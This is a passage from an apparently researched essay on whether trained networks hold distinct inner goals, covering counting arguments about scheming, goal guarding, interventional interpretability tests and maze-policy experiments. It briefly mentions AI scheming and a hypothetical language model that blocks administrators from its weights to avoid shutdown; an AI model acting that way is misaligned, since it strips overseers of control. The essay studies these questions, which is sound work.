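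Carlsmith calls this arrangement clean goal-directedness. In the messy kind, a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires produces behaviour that looks directed at a goal, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. He suspects that people fall somewhere in between. They can attempt almost any task described to them, often with decent results the first time, which suggests a reusable ability to reason about how to achieve a goal. Yet a person walking past a cookie jar may grab a cookie without deciding to, and a bond trader may do better with ingrained rules of thumb than with explicit reasoning, even though those rules would fail in a cryptocurrency market.

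Skills and values can also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably be worse at the job however hard he tries, because horror and pity will distract him. If Bob had a goal slot separate from his other values, with "do this job well" in it, his compassion shouldn't get in the way.

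Carlsmith calls it a very open question how far the mechanisms of trained networks will reflect the division between goal slot and engine. Some arguments about AI depend on the answer. In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of the same report, he considers the idea that once the slot holds a goal that is about as good as possible for earning reward, training will stop changing it and improve only the engine. He isn't sure this is right, and says it makes most sense if slot and engine are quite separable.

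### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that we shouldn't expect a goal slot at all. They mainly criticise counting arguments. As *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes them, these arguments hold that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that a huge variety of goals would lead an AI to scheme and only a few wouldn't, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that similar counting wrongly predicts that networks will memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. They suspect that people who still find it reasonable to count goals assume that goals are more fundamental than behaviour.

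They call that assumption goal realism, the view that a system's goals are inner states that explain its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only summarises patterns in behaviour. On their account, an AI learns many heuristics that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not choose to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

This account combines a prediction about what training produces with a theory of what goals are, and either could be true without the other. Even if goals are patterns in behaviour, a network might still contain a distinct internal representation of a goal. If a goal has to be an inner state, training might still produce a tangle of heuristics, and the network would then have no goals.

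### The cost of a slot

Belrose and Pope say that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. They combine this with Millidge's argument that fully separating the goal from the engine that pursues it is inefficient, and conclude that training is unlikely to produce such a separation.

Critics of the essay replied that training a system as a whole doesn't stop it from developing separate parts. Evolution selected whole animals, and they ended up with hearts, lungs and kidneys. The comparison shows only that separate parts can develop. An animal needs its heart to do the same job all its life, whereas a goal slot would be useful only to a system whose goals change.

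A general-purpose engine would have to store everything that might be relevant to any goal. That requirement is good evidence against the view that a goal is a slot read by such an engine, at least for systems with a narrow job, but not against every kind of goal realism. The steering robot's label explains which way it turns, although only a table for one building responds to the label. The robot has a goal slot without a general-purpose engine, and it doesn't have to store information for other goals.

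### The hospital planner

Even a system with an explicit inner objective may not behave as though it had that objective. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital that plans operations by asking a language model for N plans. A classifier trained on past cases estimates each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

The paper gives no figures, but invented ones can show what happens as N grows. Suppose 90 per cent of the language model's suggestions are for an ordinary operation, which the classifier gives a 3 per cent chance of leading to a lawsuit. Another 9.9 per cent add extra safety checks, which lower the predicted chance to 1 per cent. The remaining 0.1 per cent tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and the predicted chance for these is 0.1 per cent. Endless cleaning has the lowest predicted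 risk, so it is chosen whenever it appears among the N suggestions. The probability that it appears is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Number of plans compared (N) | Ordinary operation | Operation with extra checks | Endless cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost never | almost never | almost always |

The hospital looks careful when the system chooses from ten plans, but when it chooses from 10,000, the hospital has very clean rooms and performs no surgery. Patients who never get their operations would presumably sue, so the system isn't minimising lawsuits. The classifier learned from real operations, where talk of cleaning went with fewer lawsuits, so it gives an extreme score to a plan that consists only of cleaning. Choosing from even more plans would not lead the system to hack the computer that runs the classifier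 or blackmail the hospital's managers. There is no reason to expect the classifier to give such plans extreme scores, so even if the language model suggested one, a plan about cleaning would score higher.

Belrose and Pope's conclusion that inner goals would be irrelevant is stronger than their example supports. In the table, the classifier's influence raises the frequency of endless cleaning from one case in a thousand to nearly every case. If the hospital replaced it with a classifier that estimated how long patients would stay, the system would choose different plans. It would be a mistake to trust the name "lawsuit risk" as a description of what the score tracks. Someone who examined the classifier and found that it rewards any mention of cleaning could predict the disaster, while someone who had only watched the hospital run with N = 10 would expect more careful surgery.

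The example also depends on a crude classifier. A classifier that could predict what happens to untreated patients would give endless cleaning a very low score. Critics expect training to push inner objectives towards real features of the world, presumably because a system that pursues something meaningless will often perform badly. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that real systems wouldn't search by a single round of random sampling, but say that any inner search still amounts to favouring whatever an internal classifier scores highly. They may be right, but their argument doesn't establish how sophisticated such a classifier could be.

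### The frog and the fly

Belrose and Pope argue against goal realism using one of Fodor's own examples, a frog that snaps at flies. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies, so a frog that aimed at flies and a frog that aimed at black dots would snap at the same things and eat equally well. Natural selection couldn't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, think he should instead have given up the assumption that the frog has a goal with precise content. They say evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

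Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because either a fly or a black dot sets off the frog's snap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces Fodor's attempt to solve it to *Psychosemantics*. Roughly, he proposed that a state means "fly" if other things set it off only because flies do, and not the other way round. For the frog, this seems to give the answer "black dot", since flies set off the snap only because they look like dots, and a fly that matched the colour of the sky wouldn't set it off. A biologist might prefer a different answer, because dots don't feed frogs.

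The frog's inner state can affect what the frog does even if we are unsure whether it stands for flies or dots. Frogs also leap away from large looming shapes. If someone swapped the signal that flies trigger with the one that looming shapes trigger, the frog would leap away from flies, whatever exactly the two signals stand for. Descriptions of behaviour are no more precise, since "it snaps at flies" and "it snaps at black dots" summarise a normal frog's life equally well. If imprecision were a reason to reject inner goals, it would also be a reason to reject the reductionist's patterns of behaviour.

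Describing a network by its goal and describing it by its past behaviour can give different predictions when circumstances change. A comment on the essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The network learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes solved the problem, and Belrose and Pope can fairly be encouraged that such a small change was enough. But the network's good behaviour in every situation it was likely to meet in training did not determine what it would do when the coin moved.

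### Does behaviour come first?

Belrose and Pope also argue that behaviour is more basic than goals. They say an agent's goal can't change without a change in what the agent would do in at least one possible situation. In philosophical terms, they claim that goals supervene on behaviour. They add that even if a goal could change without any such difference, the change would have no practical consequences.

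Block's machine is a problem for this answer. If the chess table and the searching program make the same moves in every possible game, then on Belrose and Pope's view they must have the same goals. Yet one is much harder to change than the other. An engineer who wanted the searching program to try to lose could reverse the way it scores finished games, but to get the same result from the table she would have to replace a vast number of entries.

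Supervenience also doesn't establish what explains what. If every disease could produce a symptom that no other disease could, diseases would supervene on possible symptoms, but an infection would still cause a patient's fever.

Critics argued more simply that someone who wants to reduce goals to something more basic can reduce them to inner mechanisms. Belrose and Pope concede this option in a note, but use supervenience to argue for reducing goals to behaviour instead. Without that argument, reducing goals to mechanisms looks at least as good. The thermostat's target is just a voltage with a certain role in a circuit, and it still explains why the boiler comes on.

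Belrose and Pope's argument is stronger when they describe training, which makes some behaviour more likely without anyone writing a goal into the network. They therefore sensibly recommend predicting an AI's goals from the patterns of behaviour in its training data. But training changes behaviour only by changing the weights, and the weights then determine what the network does in situations outside its training. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which of several conflicting patterns an AI will follow in unfamiliar situations, and the answer must depend partly on what training has built into the network.

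### Where the predictions differ

A network that stores its goal in one distinct place should respond differently to interference than one that runs on many intertwined heuristics. Belrose and Pope are therefore too harsh when they complain that goal realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation.

If there is a slot, changing one inner state should make the system competently pursue a different goal. In a tangle, the same change should affect some habits and leave others serving the old goal. A small adjustment in further training could redirect a clean system, while Carlsmith expects that turning a messy one into a schemer might require changes to its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. A clean system should also work just as well towards a goal it dislikes when that goal is a means to one it has, whereas a messy one should suffer as Bob does.

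Performance in new situations is harder to interpret. Chess players almost always promote a pawn to a queen, but occasionally only a knight wins. Suppose a program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, and does so the first time it would win the game. That counts against the idea that the program has a stock of fixed habits, but not against Dennett, who would have predicted the move by assuming that the program was trying to win, without any claim about its insides. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes both behavioural tests and searches for goals in a network's internal states. Only the searches bear directly on whether there is a slot. Even successful retargeting wouldn't persuade someone who uses "goal" to mean a pattern in behaviour, since they could say that the researcher had replaced one pattern with another.

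### Which of these systems has a desire?

Philosophers' theories of desire divide in a similar way. Dispositional theories, such as Robert Stalnaker's, hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Representational theories, such as Fodor's, hold that to want something is to have an inner state that represents it and combines with beliefs to produce action. The two kinds of theory have the same implication for the map robot but differ on most other points.

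| System and supposed desire | Dispositional theory | Representational theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex robot, to reach room 12 | Barely, as it rolls past a repainted door | No |
| Steering robot, to reach room 12 | Partly, as it can't get round a closed corridor | Yes, if the label is enough to represent the room |
| Map robot, to reach room 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Dennett's chess program, to get its queen out early | Yes | No |
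| Chess version of Block's machine, to win | Yes, judging by its moves | No |
| Hospital planner with N = 10,000, to avoid lawsuits | Yes, if the classifier's estimates are its beliefs | Arguable: the score represents risk, but a built-in rule prefers low scores |

The dispositional verdict on the hospital planner may be surprising, since the planner is so bad at avoiding lawsuits, but endless cleaning would be the safest plan if its estimates were true. Its behaviour is equally consistent with a desire to avoid lawsuits combined with a false belief about cleaning, and with a desire for clean rooms combined with a true belief. Retraining the classifier on records of patients who sued because their operations never took place could show which description is better. If the planner then stopped cleaning and started operating, it would be better described as wanting to avoid lawsuits.

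## What evidence would show that an inner goal causes behaviour?

Retraining the hospital planner's classifier could reveal more about its goals than watching the planner for longer. Researchers who look for goals in a neural network likewise either measure its behaviour or change its internal states and observe the effects.

### What behaviour can measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict it. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They measure how strongly this suggests that the mouse is after the cheese by how much better that assumption predicts its moves than the assumption that it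 moves at random.

The mouse may be after the cheese without being very good at getting it. For each average level of success the mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

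MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. U is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it satisfies the supposed goal. π is the mouse's actual policy, and π* is one of the policies used to predict it. For each decision d, s is the information available to the mouse and n is the number of options. The formula adds up the prediction's advantage over random guessing across all decisions and averages it over what the mouse actually does.

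The mouse makes only one decision, and the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the most possible with two options, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.)

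The score measures evidence, so it is lower for goals that are easy to achieve by luck. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in a grid while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score fell because more policies did well.

Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that if there is no cheese, every way of moving is equally good, so we can't distinguish a wandering mouse from one pursuing cheese. They acknowledge that the formula gives 0 here, which seems right for a measure of evidence, because when there is no cheese to find, we can't learn from a mouse's movements whether it wants any. Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is harder to answer, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell.

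A more basic limit is that the formula includes the system's policy and surroundings but nothing inside the system, so all three delivery robots get the same score for reaching room 12 on an ordinary day. The score also depends on which outcomes the investigator thinks to measure and on the situations the system acts in. MacDermott and colleagues accept that studying a network's mechanisms might avoid some of these problems, though they considered behavioural methods more practical at the time.

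*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an older forum post, illustrates the same limit with a maze-solving program that might use good rules of thumb or might search, following each passage to its end before trying another. A commenter replied that the two programs would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing, and that if they behaved alike everywhere, the difference wouldn't matter. That is a good reason to test a system in many mazes, but nobody can build them all. Changing a network's internal states is one way to learn what it might do in the rest.

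### Six tests on the inside

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to test whether a system has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. Suppose a neural network controls a simulated mouse in mazes that contain both cheese and water. Before each run, a signal indicates which one to fetch. Researchers suspect that a pattern of activations represents the target, and they can check this in six ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. A goal realist and a goal reductionist should expect different results from most of these checks.

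| Test | Goal realist's prediction | Goal reductionist's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: a probe tries to tell which target the mouse is after | The probe succeeds | The probe may succeed too, since habits can also depend on the signal |
| Removal: researchers delete the state | The mouse no longer seeks the target but can still get round walls | Some habits lapse, while others still lead to the target |
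| Transfer: they copy in the state from a run with the other target | The mouse seeks the other target in its present maze | The mouse repeats moves from the other run, or mixes old and new habits |
| Retargeting: they edit the state to stand for a target they choose | The mouse reaches the new target as skilfully as the old one | Only some of its behaviour changes, and it becomes clumsier |
| Reuse: they make the same edit in many mazes | The edit works in nearly all of them | Different kinds of maze need different edits |
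| Independence: they vary the target and the mouse's information about the maze separately | Either can change without the other | No single state changes the target and leaves the information alone |

The reading test is weak because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. If the network keeps a trace of everything it receives, a probe will find the signal whether or not it affects the mouse's moves. A powerful probe might even work out the target from other information when the network itself doesn't. In maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, probes could roughly locate the goal square, but changing the activations the probes read, one layer at a time, had no effect on the model's moves.

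Deleting a state can show that it matters, but not what it represents. Taking the fuse out of a radio stops it playing jazz, although the fuse doesn't represent jazz. To guard against this kind of mistake, researchers can delete other states of a similar size for comparison and check that the mouse still moves normally in other respects. If deleting a state has no effect, the state may still have contributed to the behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in trained language models, more than one group of units can be sufficient for the same behaviour. If either of two groups could keep the mouse heading for the cheese, deleting one might change nothing.

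For the transfer test, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, called the base, replace part or all of an internal state with its value from a run on another input, called the source, and observe the output. Suppose the base maze has cheese on the left and water on the right, and the mouse is seeking the cheese. In the source maze, it is seeking water, which is on the left. After the replacement, the mouse should go right in the base maze if the copied state represents water, but keep going left if it represents "turn left". If the water were on the right in both mazes, copying either a goal or a turn would send the mouse right, so the test could not distinguish them.

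The transfer test needs a run in which the mouse already has the other target. In retargeting, the researchers write in the new target themselves and compare the mouse's skill before and after. If the mouse normally takes 12 steps on routes that could take 10, it should do about as well on the way to the new target. If the researchers adjust the activations at every step until the mouse arrives, they are steering it themselves, which can produce a false positive. They should make one simple edit and let the network do the rest.

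A more demanding test combines two goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can collect a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the big piece and a small pink one. If the rat averaged its routes to these goals, it might go straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals before choosing a route, it would take a detour to collect all three pieces. If researchers combined two goal states in a network and it took a similar detour, that would be good evidence that they had combined goals and not just movements.

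The reuse test guards against an edit that works in only one layout. It can still mislead if all the layouts have something in common. In the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, a state that meant "go right" would have led to the coin in every level. The researchers therefore need mazes of different shapes and sizes, with targets in unusual places, and they should hold some back until they have worked out the edit.

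### A goal or a belief?

A different network might control a mouse that always approaches cheese and nothing else. One of its internal states represents where the cheese is, and the rest of the network steers the mouse there. A probe can read the cheese's location from this state. If researchers delete the state, the mouse wanders. If they replace it with the state from a run in which the cheese was in another corner, the mouse goes to that corner. If they edit it to represent a corner they choose, the mouse goes there just as skilfully. The state passes the reading, removal, transfer and retargeting tests, and may well pass the reuse test too. But it represents only where the cheese is, so it is more like a belief than a goal.

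The independence test can tell this mouse from the one that fetches cheese or water on request. In a simple maze with two arms, the mouse with two possible targets should behave like this:

| Target | Mouse registers cheese on the left, water on the right | Mouse registers cheese on the right, water on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Goes left | Goes right |
| Water | Goes right | Goes left |

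The cheese-only mouse has only the top row. Researchers can make it go left or right by editing its information about the cheese, but they can't make it seek water without changing what it registers about the maze. In the mouse with two targets, they should find one state that they can edit to move it between rows, and others that they can edit to move it between columns. They can use probes to check that editing the target did not change the information about the maze.

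Millikan's distinction between descriptive and directive representations suggests a further check. Researchers could edit the location state so that the mouse heads for an empty corner, then let it see the corner. If the state works like a belief, it should change once the mouse sees that the cheese isn't there, and the mouse should turn round. If the state works like a goal to be in that corner, seeing no cheese there should not change it. The check can mislead if the network records the cheese's position once and never updates it, because a belief that can't be corrected could look like a goal.

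Even a test for independence can give a false positive. The state that changes from cheese to water might represent only which signal the mouse received, and the network might have a fixed tendency to fetch whatever the signal indicates. The state would then be independent of the mouse's information about the maze but not of its information about the signal. To rule this out, researchers could look for a state that changes which target the mouse seeks while a probe still decodes the signal as "cheese". A simple system may not have separate states for the signal and the goal. The steering robot has just one label, which both records its instruction and determines where it goes, much as Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations both describe and direct.

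The location state gives no evidence about whether the cheese-only mouse has a goal. Its tendency to approach cheese might depend on a goal stored in its weights, or it might be a reflex. To find out, researchers would have to change the weights, not just the activations.

### Change the route, not the goal

A system can pass all six tests without planning, as the steering robot could. Devaluation experiments don't test for planning either, because they change how much an outcome is worth. A test for planning has to keep the goal the same and change how the system can reach it.

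Suppose the shortest route to the cheese is through the left-hand passage, and researchers block that passage several turns ahead, in a layout not used in training. They use probes to check that the network's target is still cheese and that it has detected the block, since even a planner can't avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected. A system that plans should go right at the first junction, while one that learned a fixed turn for each junction and target should go left and run into the block.

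A network trained on thousands of mazes could pass this test without planning, because it might have learned to respond directly to patterns of blocked passages, as Millidge's amortised optimisers do. To show planning, researchers would need to find states that, before the mouse moves, represent the possible routes and how good each one is. They could then swap the evaluations of two routes while leaving the network's information about the maze unchanged. If the mouse took the other route, that would suggest it chooses by comparing the evaluations. This result would not be conclusive, because a state that looks like the evaluation of a route might only be an early form of the decision to take it.

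### Can any network match any algorithm?

Researchers often have a hypothesis about the whole procedure a network follows. For the mouse, they might suppose that the network works out the target T from the signal, finds where T is in the maze, and turns that way. Causal abstraction makes such hypotheses exact. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if intervening on the algorithm's variables and on the corresponding states of the network has matching results. If replacing T in the algorithm changes its output from left to right, replacing the corresponding state in the network should do the same. The usual measure is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of trials in which the altered network's output matches the altered algorithm's.

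A network may spread T over many units. In that case, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations as a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to represent T. They replace those numbers and convert the result back into activations. The simplest maps only rotate the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated ones.

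Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make the method uninformative. If a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map makes the network match it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every output can be produced from every layer, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can in effect recognise which inputs the activations came from, work out the algorithm's answer itself, and supply activations that make the network give that answer.

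They also tried this on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Complicated maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on untrained models with random weights, which can't do the task. So a sufficiently flexible method could find a goal variable in a network that has never learned anything.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry that, by a loose enough standard, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Many people expected stricter causal requirements to solve this problem. Causal abstraction is one such requirement, so *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the new result as a return of the old problem.

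One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the experiments on sentences, rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, as one would hope. But researchers need a reason to ban complicated maps, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some information in complicated ways. Another response is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. The complicated map failed when the names in the test sentences were all new. This is encouraging for the retargeting and reuse tests, provided researchers try targets and mazes that they didn't use to find the state.

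### When part of a state does more than the whole

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way that even a simple map can mislead. Suppose x and y are two activations in the mouse's network. When the cheese is on the left, x is 1, and when it is on the right, x is −1, but nothing later in the network uses x. In ordinary runs y is always 0, and the mouse finds its way using other activations. But if y were set to 1, the mouse would go left.

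In the base run the cheese is on the right, so (x, y) is (−1, 0). In the source run it is on the left, so (x, y) is (1, 0). The researchers copy only the part of the difference between the runs that lies along the diagonal between the x and y axes. The whole difference is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 1). Now y is 1 and the mouse goes left, which makes it look as if the researchers transferred the state that guides it. But in normal operation x has no effect and y never changes, so neither guides the mouse.

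Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a real language model. The part of their chosen direction that best distinguished two kinds of sentence had no effect on the output, while the part that did affect the output was nearly inactive in normal use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that an intervention isn't faulty merely because it uses directions that later parts of the network ignore. That seems right as a general rule, so researchers need a more specific test for whether an intervention created the effect they measured.

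In the example, copying the whole state (both x and y) from the source run gives (1, 0), so y stays at 0 and the mouse doesn't turn. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when researchers divide a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Here, copying the part at right angles to the diagonal would set y to −1, which cancels the 1 from copying the part along the diagonal.

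Copying part of a network's state often changes its behaviour more than copying the whole state does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz had a small language model judge a film review, copying one learned direction shifted its answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the full replacement rather than to produce the largest effect possible. A researcher who claims to have found a goal state should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole state. If copying the whole state doesn't redirect the network's behaviour but copying a small part does, that part is poor evidence of a goal that the network normally uses.

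Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a method can also link two unrelated directions that are both active in normal use. They imagine a language model in which one direction represents whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Linking the two could make it look as if the model wrote "is" for men and "are" for women. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, they found links of this kind using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. If a similar link in the mouse's network joined the colour of the maze's walls to the direction of the mouse's next turn, researchers might mistake the result for a preference for red mazes.

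### More than one explanation

Several explanations of a network's behaviour can fit the evidence equally well. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained small networks on simple tasks so that they could list and check every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), they report that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and that one part could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and one algorithm could match several sets of directions within it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the explanation can also depend on how researchers do the analysis. Varying seven defensible choices of method produced explanations that weren't functionally interchangeable.

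When rival explanations fit the same results, it is easier to tell whether there is a goal if they all include one. For example, an engineer could describe the steering robot as having one large table with a column for each room, or 20 small tables with a label that selects one. Both descriptions include the label and make the same predictions. It is harder when only one explanation includes a goal. For the cheese-only mouse, "its goal is to reach that corner" and "it registers cheese in that corner and always approaches cheese" both fit the results of the first four tests. Researchers can still look for an intervention where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as letting the mouse see that the corner is empty. A good score for one explanation is therefore much stronger evidence when a rival explanation has failed the same test.

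### Chalmers's log of thoughts

Chalmers argues that interpreting an AI system should include finding its propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief and desire towards something that could be true or false. He calls this propositional interpretability. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network isn't enough, because they could belong to "kill humans" or to "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition would still leave open whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, gives it a certain probability, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

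Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of all a system's most relevant attitudes. An entry for the map robot might record that it believes it is at junction 5, gives a probability of 0.9 to the east corridor being open, and has the goal of being in room 12. To produce such a record, researchers would need to know both what a state represents and whether it works as a belief or a goal, which the independence test is meant to show. Chalmers applies the word "attitude" to simple systems as well as people, so researchers can log a robot's goals without first settling whether it has a mind.

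He presents this as a new version of an older project, radical interpretation. The philosopher David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man named Karl and had to work out his beliefs and desires. In Donald Davidson's version, we have only Karl's behaviour to go on. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* objects that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might tie as the best interpretation of a system's behaviour and internal organisation, in which case there would be no single correct log to recover.

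The hospital planner shows how this can happen, and why the problem may be smaller than it looks. Its behaviour fits two pairs of belief and desire, but the two pairs predict different results when someone corrects the planner's information about untreated patients. If two logs predicted the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment could decide between them. But either log would then serve for many practical purposes, because both would give the same prediction for any change a developer could make. An investigator who has only one log and hasn't compared it with a rival is in a much worse position.

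### How precise does a goal have to be?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, measuring shows how well a model of goals fits a system, not what goals the system has. One of their reasons is that different systems could pursue the same goal through very different internal states. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but the probes did no better than chance.

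In this experiment, the two tasks left no common mark on the weights that those probes could detect, but an individual network could still have had a state that determined what it did. If 1,000 engineers each built a steering robot, the voltages that stood for room 12 would differ between robots, and a probe trained on all the robots might well fail. An engineer could still find the label in any one robot by changing voltages and watching where the robot went.

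They also argue that a goal need not be represented at all. They cite experiments by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells in mice that track the animal's progress through a task. A mouse with such cells might reach several destinations by tracking its progress, without any internal state that represents the destination. This is possible, and interventions could help to test it. Resetting a record of progress should make the mouse repeat part of its task, while changing a goal should send it somewhere else.

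Their strongest argument, which they call granularity, is that whatever goal an investigator describes, someone can add another detail and ask whether that is part of the goal too. If the investigator says a mouse wants cheese, someone can ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it now and eat it later, and whether the protein alone would satisfy it.

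Experiments can answer some of these questions. Suppose every piece of cheese the mouse has met was yellow, square, soft, smelly and edible, and that its goal is to get something with a particular property or combination of properties from this list. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible goals, and all of them fit its behaviour so far. Now researchers put the target state for cheese into the network and offer the mouse a yellow square of hard, odourless plastic. If it goes to the plastic as readily as it went to cheese, its goal must be something yellow, something square, or something both yellow and square. Testing it with a red square would narrow these down further. But the list of properties could always be longer, so no series of experiments would describe the goal completely.

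As with the frog and the fly, granularity limits how precisely anyone can say what a goal is. Even people often don't know whether they would accept a substitute until someone offers them one. Still, an inner state can cause the mouse to seek one thing rather than another. The investigator chooses which differences to test, but the result depends on which way the mouse runs.

The missing precision matters when two descriptions of a goal predict different behaviour in a situation nobody has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. Its goal might be to keep everyone out or to avoid being switched off. Either goal would lead it to block an administrator who wanted to shut it down. Its developers could test which description is better by having an administrator request access in a way that plainly leaves the model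 running, and checking whether it still blocks the request.

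## Do game-playing networks contain goals that steer them?

Researchers have studied a real network that steers a mouse towards cheese, using several of the same tests as for the imaginary mouse that fetches cheese or water on request. Others have looked inside a network that solves Sokoban puzzles and one that plays chess. Nobody built a planner into any of the three networks, although the chess network normally works alongside one.

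### The mouse and the corner

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the network that ran right instead of collecting the coin, also trained a network on mazes. This network receives a small picture of a maze and moves a mouse one square at a time towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

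Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first tested whether anything predicts which way the mouse will go, using about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner fork at some square. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for how many steps the mouse would have to walk. This distance shouldn't affect a system that only compares the lengths of the routes, since the mouse can't go through walls. The choice looks more like an urge triggered by the sight of nearby cheese.

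A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, laid out roughly like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that were most active wherever the cheese was.

They then copied activations between mazes. If the 11 channels affect the mouse only by carrying the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. In 200 mazes, they recorded the network's most likely move at the square where the two paths part. This move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the copied activations came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry a little other information. The new location will often lie down the same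 passage as the old one, which leaves the right move unchanged, so the 40 per cent isn't a success rate.

In the most striking experiment, the researchers changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations (128 × 16 × 16), setting it to +5.5 in channel 55. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation's position.

### How well the edit works

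To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze and aimed the edit at each square in turn. For each target, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of a correct step along the direct path, which made long and short paths comparable. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. With a 0.647 probability of taking each step correctly, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

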